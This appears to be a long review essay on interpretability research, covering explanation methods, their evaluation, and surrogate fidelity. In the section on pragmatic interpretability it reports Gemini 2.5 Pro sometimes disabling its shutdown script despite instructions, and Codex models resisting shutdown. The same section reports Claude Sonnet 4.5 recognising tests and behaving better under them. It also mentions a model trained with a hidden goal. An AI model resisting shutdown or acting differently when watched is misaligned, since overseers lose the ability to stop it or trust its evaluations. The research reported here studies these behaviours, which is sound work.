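Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend choosing between two kinds of Shapley value according to the question. Values that are "true to the model" credit only the features the model uses, while values that are "true to the data" share credit among correlated features. In one experiment, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by the true-to-the-data values recovered more of the 40. On loan data, the true-to-the-model values did better. Hypothetical applicants' predicted risk of default fell much further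 when they changed the features ranked highest by these values than when they changed those ranked highest by the other kind.

The first step can also keep features that distort the causal analysis. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, birth weight is strongly associated with both smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths, but smoking also affects birth weight. Analysts who adjust for birth weight find that, among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, which makes smoking look protective. An expert can see that birth weight shouldn't be adjusted for, and Karim and colleagues ask for expert knowledge at this point. But Hernán and colleagues stress that expert causal knowledge is fallible, so the pipeline can't prove that the features it keeps are causes.

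The three levels are more useful for checking whether a claim goes further than its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the internals of language models, using refusals of harmful requests as the example. Researchers may find that activity in one layer predicts whether the model will refuse, which is an association. If they replace that activity and the model refuses more often, they have evidence about an intervention, but they haven't shown that this layer is the only mechanism for refusal.

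In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. They assigned each claim a level based partly on verbs such as "encodes". Researchers may use these verbs loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear wording than of false findings.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

A science also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe that researchers largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, so by their definition the evidence must come from people at some point.

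"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that not every system needs explaining. People trust postal-code sorting without an explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because the problem is well understood. Explanations are needed when nobody can state the problem completely. A lender may want to avoid discrimination, for example, without being able to list every form it could take, so no test score will show that it has succeeded. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the stated objective left out.

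Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real tasks with the people who normally do them. Researchers might give doctors an explanation and measure whether their diagnoses improve. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would improve them.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit laypeople. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. In the last two tasks, the correct answer depends on what the model does, even when its output is wrong.

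Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a weighted sum, instead of testing people. This avoids the expense of a user study, but it assumes that earlier studies with people have linked the proxy to better understanding. A proxy can be misleading. The rule list that Bastani and colleagues tested would have scored better than their tree on length, but fewer students answered one of the questions correctly with it.

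To connect the three kinds, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and cells recording how well people did each task with each method. A statistical technique called matrix factorisation could then look for a few underlying factors that account for the results, much as a film service infers tastes from ratings, and predict which method would suit an untried task. They suggest that these factors might include how much time the user has, how much the user knows, and how many separate pieces of information the explanation contains. Researchers could test each possible factor in simplified experiments before paying for experiments on real tasks.

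Filling in the table would be expensive, since ten tasks and ten methods already require 100 experiments with experts. In the meantime, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend matching the evaluation to the claim. Researchers can show that a model is sparser by counting its terms, but to claim that a method helps doctors, they have to test it with doctors or run an experiment on a closely related task.

### Networks as natural phenomena

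Experiments with users show whether an explanation helps, but they don't necessarily reveal how neural networks work in general. In an essay at the end of 2022, Been Kim argued that researchers were building explanation tools mostly by trial and error, and that they should also study models the way other scientists study humans. Drug developers need clinical trials, but they also use biology and genetics to learn about the body before any trial begins.

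Kim gives an example from image recognition. Researchers at the University of Tübingen found that neural networks rely more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on shape. If an explanation of one prediction highlights the pixels along an elephant's outline, a reader will probably conclude that the network recognised the shape. Someone who knows the Tübingen result will suspect that it responded to the skin along the edge. The explanation alone doesn't show which is right, so how people should read it depends partly on general findings about networks.

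Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop this approach in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal components and their causal roles. They call interpretability a "strange science". A neural network is a mathematical object made by people, but researchers study it by experiment, as they would a natural phenomenon. Researchers can record every number inside it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part, but they still don't know why it behaves as it does.

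The Explanatory View is that a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations on its internal representations. Researchers can try to extract this explanation, and they can be right or wrong about it.

This leads to a stricter standard than matching outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. For example, suppose two programs sum the whole numbers from 1 to n. One adds them in turn, so for n = 4 it gets 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, so it gets 20 and then 10. They return the same answer for every n, but the second would be a false account of how the first works. The surrogates in the earlier sections are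 designed only for behavioural faithfulness.

The standard also requires a way to determine what the intermediate steps represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose researchers think that a pattern of activity in the lender's network represents a recent missed payment. First, the pattern must carry information about missed payments that a simple program can detect. Second, the network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the predictions worse. Third, inserting the pattern while the network processes someone who always paid on time should make the network treat that person as having missed a payment. A pattern that meets only the first criterion may carry information that the network doesn't use.

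Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

- They are model-level, so they concern the network itself and not the whole product, with its prompts and tools.
- They are ontic, which means they refer to things that are really in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- They are causal-mechanistic, tracing each step from input to output without gaps.
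- They are falsifiable, so evidence could show them to be wrong.

The first property limits what the field can achieve, since a complete explanation of a network may not explain a product that combines several networks. The second excludes idealised surrogates like those Fleisher defends by analogy with the gas law.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a weakness in this view, which is that a network might rely on concepts no human can grasp, however good the explanation. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They explain why the field needs this assumption but do not argue that it is true.

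It is also uncertain whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, though they accept that the most useful explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single right way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain the same animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules, and no one level is the correct one. This is a problem for the idea of a unique explanation, but it does not stop interpretability from being a science, because claims about cells are still testable. The problem is more serious if two incompatible explanations at the same level fit all the available evidence, which is known as the problem of identifiability.

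### Reverse engineering a whole network

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to fully understand how a network works. By late 2025, some research groups had moved to more pragmatic goals, and supporters of the ambitious goal defended it with two main arguments.

Supporters of this view compare testing a model from the outside with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and a programmer can form a mistaken picture from many of them. A debugger shows the program's full state, so it can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside the model matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is hiding its aims during tests.

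The other argument is that engineers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding the reason gives them a better chance of seeing whether it still applies to future kinds of models.

Supporters also argue that they can measure progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a language model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. By late 2025, researchers could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the newer work used networks trained from the start to have few connections, while the 2022 work used an ordinary network. Supporters also concede that every existing method scores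 zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

Critics doubt that anyone can completely understand a large model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't fully avoid this problem, because a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Researchers could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from outside tests, but then it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Supporters accept that complete understanding may be impossible, but think the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

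### Definitions and falsifiable claims before new methods

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that promise to help people such as developers, doctors or customers. They largely exempt research that studies a model's internals mainly for scientific understanding. They argue that the field has reversed the natural order of research by producing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve.

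To support this, they surveyed 617 papers on explaining machine learning from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. As a check, they asked the same questions about smaller sets of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

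| Share of papers that claim to | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition of the goal | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Test faithfulness to the model | 56% | 62% | 55% |

The large gap between new methods and definitions is probably real, but the smaller percentages are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If the model is wrong on 12% of questions, its errors are about as common as the definitions it was counting.

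The survey also covers methods that its authors don't criticise. Papers mainly about models that are interpretable by construction outnumbered those mainly about post-hoc explanations by about two to one. The survey counts a new kind of rule list as a new method, although its users don't have to check an explanation against a separate black box.

Missing definitions have practical consequences. Someone who uses LIME has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation this setting is meant to control. Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing it could make a relevant feature disappear. Unless someone defines what the coefficient should measure, an analyst has no basis for judging which setting is right. Counterfactual explanations are better defined because they have a precise goal, which is to find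 the smallest feasible change to the input that would reverse the decision.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. A paper should define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. It should also name a concrete use and test the method with people in that setting. "This explanation builds trust" is too vague to refute. A lender could test a more specific claim, such as "Applicants who read this explanation will find more errors in their records than applicants who don't," and find no difference.

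### The precedent of deep learning

One objection is that deep learning didn't develop in this order. Engineers found architectures and training methods that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes modern AI as a field that advanced mainly through experiments and benchmark scores, despite a limited understanding of how its systems work. If interpretability followed the same path, researchers could keep inventing methods and expect the definitions to come later.

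Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress. When someone proposed a new image classifier, everyone could see whether it made fewer mistakes, so the field could discard bad ideas without knowing why they failed. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so more methods would add to the confusion. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

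Moshkovitz and colleagues answer two related objections. Some researchers may think that many current methods are too flawed to build a theory on. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for later methods, and need not be theorems about current ones. Others may expect practical work to bring benefits sooner. They reply that shared principles could save years of effort on dead ends, though they have no example of this from explanation research.

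Their reply about deep learning supports measurement more convincingly than it supports formal definitions. Nguyen notes that AI researchers never agreed on a definition of intelligence and instead worked on specific abilities, such as problem-solving and language use. Deep learning progressed without that definition because researchers could measure performance on particular tasks. Explanation researchers could do the same with the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, for instance by counting how many wrong refusals loan officers catch with and without an explanation.

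## The view that interpretability is a set of tools

People who see interpretability as a set of tools judge a method by what its output lets someone do that they couldn't do before, and they drop methods that don't help. If loan officers catch more wrong refusals with an explanation than without it, the lender has a good reason to use it. On this view, a regulator, an engineer and a refused applicant can use different tools because they need to do different things. Nobody has to wait for researchers to agree on what an explanation is, just as people used thermometers for more than a century before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules.

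Researchers have taken this idea in two directions. A group at the University of Tübingen compares explanations to averages and other summaries of data, and wants each explanation to answer a clear question. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind cares less about what a method's output means than about whether the method helps with an important task.

### Explanations as statistics of a function

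A statistic of a dataset turns a large table into a few numbers. The mean, for example, turns a list of incomes into one. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, which appeared in 2024 and which they revised in 2025, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that LIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods do the same thing to a model. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

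F(f, D, x) → k numbers

where f is the model, D is a distribution of inputs and x is one particular input. A statistic doesn't have to use all three. The lender's error rate depends on the model and on who applies, but not on any single applicant. The slope of the score at one applicant's income depends on the model and that applicant. Shapley values use all three.

The definition is deliberately broad, so a useless summary also counts. To identify the useful summaries, Bordt and colleagues ask whether a statistic has an interpretation. A statistic has one if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the link between the idea and the formula is clear. Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the idea is informal, but two kinds of argument come close. One is to show that several independent attempts to formalise the idea are equivalent. This happened in the 1930s, when Turing, Church and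 others separately defined computable functions and their definitions turned out to cover the same ones. The other is to list the properties that any formalisation should have and prove that only one formula has them all.

Counterfactual explanations pass the test. "With €5,000 less debt you would have qualified" answers the question of what would have changed the decision. Its limits are also clear, since it applies to one applicant and may not help the next. Anchors pass too, because each one specifies the region in which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

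Feature attributions are supposed to show which features were important to a prediction. Bordt and colleagues argue that they fail, because different methods give very different scores for the same prediction and so can't all be measuring the same thing.

This argument shows that the methods do not all measure a single "importance", but an individual method could still answer a narrower question. The mean of five incomes of €20,000, €20,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €190,000 is €60,000, and the median is €30,000. Both numbers are meaningful because statisticians know what each one describes. Some attributions also have a known meaning. With a very wide kernel, for example, a LIME coefficient compares the average score inside the applicant's bin with the overall average. An analyst can correctly read the coefficient as that comparison, but would be guessing if they read it as importance.

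Shapley values are better justified, because Lundberg and Lee derive them from stated requirements. But a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, which is rarely what an applicant wants to know.

### Misreadings, and the case of fairness

Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis being tested, called the null hypothesis, is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a drawer holds 99 fair coins and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it five times and gets five heads. A fair coin does this one time in 32, so the p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair is about 3%. But the chance that this coin is fair is about 76%, because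 almost every coin in the drawer is fair.

Bordt and colleagues argue that if trained scientists misread p-values, people will certainly misread explanations, which are more complicated and often have no agreed meaning. A common mistake is to assume that a feature with a score of zero had no effect on the prediction, when the zero may come only from LIME's kernel width. They conclude that most explanations, with the exception of counterfactuals, will mainly help people trained in data science.

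They also object to using explanations to decide whether a model is fair. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another. The lender's black box doesn't use group membership, but it uses income, which is lower on average in the second group. An attribution that credits only the inputs the model uses will give group membership a score of zero. Someone who takes this as proof of fairness will miss a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates, which a simple count reveals. Fairness measures are statistics of functions too, and they already have a clear meaning, so the lender should calculate one directly. An explanation can then help engineers find which input causes the gap.

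The lender still has to choose a measure. It could compare the groups' approval rates or how often each group's reliable borrowers are refused, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The lender needs such measurements even if the model is interpretable. Anyone can see from an additive model how a higher income would change the score, but whether the model disadvantages a group in practice also depends on who applies.

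### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Bordt and colleagues extend their analogy to mechanistic interpretability. They write that a post-hoc method applies one fixed statistic to every model, whereas mechanistic researchers search for a statistic that reveals something about a particular model. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent years on such searches, with the long-term goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why it had changed its approach.

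The team wants to help ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turns out well. It can't experiment on AGI, so it chooses a problem that is likely to matter and then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers more confident about the real goal. They try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve the model's internals. They still follow their curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether it has produced anything that helps with an objective task.

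Nanda's main example comes from another company, Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, which means acting against its developers' intentions. The rate was 0%, but because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and the other saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one record from the other to get a list of numbers called a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the model's activity during the tests, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda points out that one subtraction achieved this, while the search for a near-complete understanding of models had contributed almost nothing.

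The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as the idea of being tested. If so, removing the vector could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

The second example is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. These networks represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature means. At first, the team measured how accurately the networks could reconstruct the original activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but Nanda says the team learned little in the first half of the year because nobody knew what a better score was good for.

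The team then tried the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept to look for, autoencoders did worse than simpler methods such as steering vectors and linear probes (weighted sums of the model's activity, fitted to detect a concept). But autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

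In a third case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. However, Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so this explanation doesn't cover every model's behaviour.

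The team's later work, much of which Engels co-wrote or supervised, continues in this direction. One informal update reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. Another traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A follow-up considers filtering those examples. These findings concern behaviour and training data more than internal mechanisms. The team accepts that much of its work is no longer classic mechanistic interpretability, and says the label doesn't matter.

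The two groups disagree about what a good test score shows. Bordt and colleagues think benchmarks can reveal some properties of a method but can't give its output a meaning. They say it would be absurd to test the mean against the median on a collection of income distributions, since each is right for its own question. The DeepMind team thinks comparing methods on a test is often the best way to choose between them. Much of this disagreement comes from how the output is used. An engineer who wants to stop a model from recognising tests can try several vectors and keep the one that works best, but a refused applicant only reads the explanation, so it has to mean something.

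### Explanation engineering

In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose turning the choice of tools into a discipline called explanation engineering. They model it on requirements engineering, in which software developers establish what a system has to do before they build it. Designers would list the people who need an explanation, such as users, developers, regulators and insurers, and write down each group's goals, rather than define "explanation" once for everyone.

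Designers would pair each goal with a measurement. If the lender wants applicants to understand its model, for example, it can test whether they can predict the model's decisions on new cases. Designers would then settle conflicts between goals. In a self-driving car, a detailed explanation may take too long to produce, because the driver has to know immediately whether to take over. Designers would choose a method only after settling these conflicts, then turn its output into text or pictures and design the screen that displays it. For models too complex to explain directly, Gomes and colleagues suggest starting with LIME and comparing other methods against it.

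This gives designers a practical list of questions, but the result depends on the goals they choose. One suggested goal is trust, which designers could measure by how much people rely on the system. Gomes and colleagues themselves give an example of how this could go wrong, in which a self-driving car stops whenever it rains and a separate model explains its actions. Passengers prefer to hear that the car stopped for a red light, so the explaining model learns to give that reason. The false explanation would probably score higher on trust than the true one. Gomes and colleagues also list fidelity as something to measure, but acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how well an explanation captures what a model has learned. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could capture an idea as broad as trust.

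### Checking outputs and studying mechanisms

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose to stop giving users post-hoc explanations of black boxes and to divide the work into two levels. At what they call the pragmatic level, experts would treat the model as a black box and certify it by checking its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. At the epistemic level, researchers would study how models work, for scientific purposes and to help developers. Developers could still use LIME and SHAP as analysis tools, but a lender could no longer use them to justify a decision to an applicant.

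They compare the first level to medicine. Patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how the drugs work because they trust certified doctors and pharmacists. An applicant could rely on a credit model in the same way if independent experts had tested it.

Afroogh and colleagues think the problems with surrogates can't be fixed. They argue that a surrogate that matched the black box completely would be unnecessary, a point close to Rudin's, while one that matched it incompletely would require a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on forever. But an analyst can run both models on the same inputs and see where they disagree, without building a third.

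Certification shows the public how often a model is right, which a surrogate can't do, but it doesn't explain to the refused applicant why the lender said no. Afroogh and colleagues also admit that experts have biases, that certification could be slow, and that powerful groups could capture it.

The two levels are also harder to separate than the medical comparison suggests. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Experts who checked such a model's predictions at one hospital might well certify it, because workflow there does predict who has sepsis. The model could then fail at a hospital with different routines. Experts who knew what the model relied on would know to test it at such a hospital first.

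### When a tool works for unknown reasons

The sepsis example illustrates the main objection to the toolkit view, which Joshi and colleagues direct at the DeepMind programme in particular. Success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the tool would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which requires a test with a magnet because looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference. Similarly, a proxy task may never create the conditions in which a good tool and a bad one behave differently.

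They cite several tools that worked at first and then failed. After researchers changed a fact stored in a language model, rephrasing the question brought back the old answer. Steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. Probes built on sparse autoencoders stopped working when the data changed.

The DeepMind team gives a similar warning about its own approach. A lie detector might flag a lie only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It would catch 95% of the lies in a test where 95 out of 100 contain such an admission, but only 5% in real use if just five out of 100 do. The team therefore recommends that researchers look for cases where their own results fail, including by testing them on different data.

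The reply to the broader objection is that an explanation can look like understanding without providing any. Nanda says that researchers can very easily fool themselves, and the rising scores of the autoencoders are a good example. Joshi and colleagues agree that those scores can mislead, because an autoencoder can blend its features, so that one stands for a mixture of speech and music, and still reconstruct the model's activity equally well. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features have the meanings researchers give them.

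A proxy task can also test understanding directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. A convincing but false account of the model would have failed this test. The test was easier than the real problem, though, because the teams received training data with some obviously suspicious documents that a good search could find.

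Critics also worry that researchers who must always name a use for their work will miss the most important discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be right and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research, but it claims that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work.

Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach as quick to have an impact and easy to apply to large models, but only moderately robust against a model that deceives its testers. They rate the ambitious approach as slow and hard to scale, but highly robust. These ratings are judgements, and the high robustness rating describes what the ambitious approach would offer if it succeeded, since it has so far produced results mainly in small, controlled settings.

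### How much a tool's user needs to know

Joshi and colleagues also suggest that the standard of evidence can depend on the use, because different uses require different amounts of knowledge about a model's internals. This suggestion brings the two sides closer.

Suppose a lender's network keeps track of missed payments, m, and debt, d, but researchers can only read two mixtures of them, u = m + d and v = m − d. If they want to predict a decision that depends on m + 2d, the mixtures are good enough, because

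m + 2d = 1.5u − 0.5v

Suppose an engineer believes that u stands for missed payments and raises it by 1 while leaving v alone. Both m and d rise by 0.5, so the engineer has also changed the debt. The same readings can be used to predict the network's decisions perfectly without separating the two quantities, but an engineer who wants to change only one of them has to separate them.

The branch manager who forecasts approvals with a surrogate that leaves out the postcode faces a similar limit. The forecasts will get worse if the lender opens a branch in a city where income and postcode aren't closely correlated. A manager who knows only that the surrogate matched 95% of past decisions has no particular reason to test it on applications from the new city before relying on it, but one who knows that the black box uses the postcode does.

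## Does matching a model's outputs show why it gives them?

A branch manager who knows that a surrogate matched 95% of a lender's past decisions might conclude that it will keep matching the black box on new kinds of applicants, that it rejects people because of the same features, and that it has captured whatever makes the black box good at predicting repayment. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Reliably predicting the black box's decisions may be enough on the toolkit view, but not on the scientific one.

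### Matching on other inputs

Fidelity is an average, so it depends on which inputs the analyst averages over. Suppose a surrogate matches the black box's answer for 99% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones. Its fidelity is about 95% at a branch where one applicant in ten is self-employed, but about 80% at a branch where half are, although neither model has changed.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds this dependence into the definition. For a model that outputs a probability, the disagreement is

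D_μ(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from μ

where f is the black box, g is the surrogate and μ is the distribution of inputs that the explanation should cover. This need not be the distribution that the analyst used to fit the surrogate. The average gives most weight to regions where many inputs fall, so it can hide a bad match in a sparse one.

With a local surrogate, the region with few samples is often the one that matters. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations where its prediction was close to 50%, and fitted a surrogate around each from 3,000 random variations. Only 4.3% of the test variations landed in the innermost zone, next to the location being explained. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.109 in that zone and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. On a score similar to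 R², which compares the surrogates with a constant guess, they scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 in the innermost zone. At the exact location, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. This was a hard case, because the network's output changes quickly near 50% and the variations spread across much of the data. But when a model decides on applications, applicants close to the borderline are the most likely to ask what would have changed the decision.

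The variations may also include inputs that the black box will never receive. When Burger added random noise to five numerical fields in US census records, 73% of the altered records were physically impossible, mostly because they contained negative values for capital gains or capital losses. If a person has zero in both fields, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Noise that preserved the correlations between fields produced impossible records just as often.

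LIME's own sampler did much better in a separate test, with only 0.2% impossible records, but the six fields in that test didn't include capital gains or losses. A program that detects unusual records still flagged 36% of the sampler's records, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen before. Burger then compared the surrogates with the black box on real people similar to the person being explained. The squared disagreement was 0.017 for LIME's surrogates and 0.006 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. The two procedures differ in several ways, so unrealistic inputs may not be the only cause of this difference. An analyst who wants to know how the black box handles strange applications may even prefer unrealistic inputs.

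A surrogate can also match a model on every kind of input it was tested on and still fail on a new kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained the networks to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the matching opening one. It does this through attention, a mechanism that determines which earlier positions to draw information from.

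Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that control a network's attention, as researchers often do to make a network readable. With those numbers reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original network.

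Another simplification would have led a researcher to the opposite mistake, overestimating how well the original network handles deep nesting. This one put all attention on the single highest-scoring position, and it matched the original on everything except strings nested more deeply than those in training. The original got about 75% of these deeper strings right, and the simplified network did slightly better.

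The first failure probably occurred because the reduced numbers kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. Coarse information is enough for most familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases, but a feature the network represents only weakly might still disappear.

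The researchers found a similar gap in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make the simplified versions less accurate. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

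To conclude that a surrogate will match the model on new inputs, an analyst needs to test it on a sample of them, including the case being explained. If the new inputs aren't available yet but resemble the old ones, the analyst can still limit how far fidelity could fall. Suppose no combination of features is more than three times as common among applicants in a new city as in the old data. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 5% of the old data can then disagree on at most 15% of the new applicants. This limit doesn't hold if the new city has kinds of applicant that the old data lacked.

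### Relying on the same features

A surrogate can match the black box's outputs while using different features, like the one that replaced the postcode with income. Even surrogates of the same form, fitted to the same black box, can use different features from one another. In another of Burger's experiments, shuffling the columns of the local sample changed the top-ranked feature in between 16% and 20% of explanations. Drawing a new sample alone changed it in 8%. The surrogates' disagreement with the black box on real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a fidelity score could not have shown which ranking to believe.

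In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the same inference on language models. Researchers outside the large AI companies usually can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they study an open model and hope the findings carry over. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models: four each from the open Llama and Qwen families, two of OpenAI's GPT models and one of Google's Gemini models.

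They used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. For every prompt they recorded the model's log-odds,

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which is positive when the model favours "yes" and grows with its confidence. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far ℓ changed. That change is the sentence's influence on the answer. To compare two models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's.

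The median r² across all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for the influence of sentences. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. On this dataset, every pair agreed less about influence than about predictions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on influence fell to 0.17.

An r² of 0.45 is well above the 0.175 that shuffled influence scores gave by chance, so the models share some of their reasons. But repeated measurements of the same models gave at least 0.913, so much of the difference between the models is real and not measurement noise.

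The comparison with 0.72 needs more care, because predictions agree partly through both models giving higher log-odds to "yes" when it is the correct answer. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +2 when the correct answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", and their log-odds vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. If half the questions have each answer, r² is 0.64 over all the questions but zero among the "yes" questions alone. A sentence's influence is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared average cancels out and doesn't raise the agreement.

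Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by separating the questions according to the correct answer.

| Questions | Median r², predictions | Median r², influence of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
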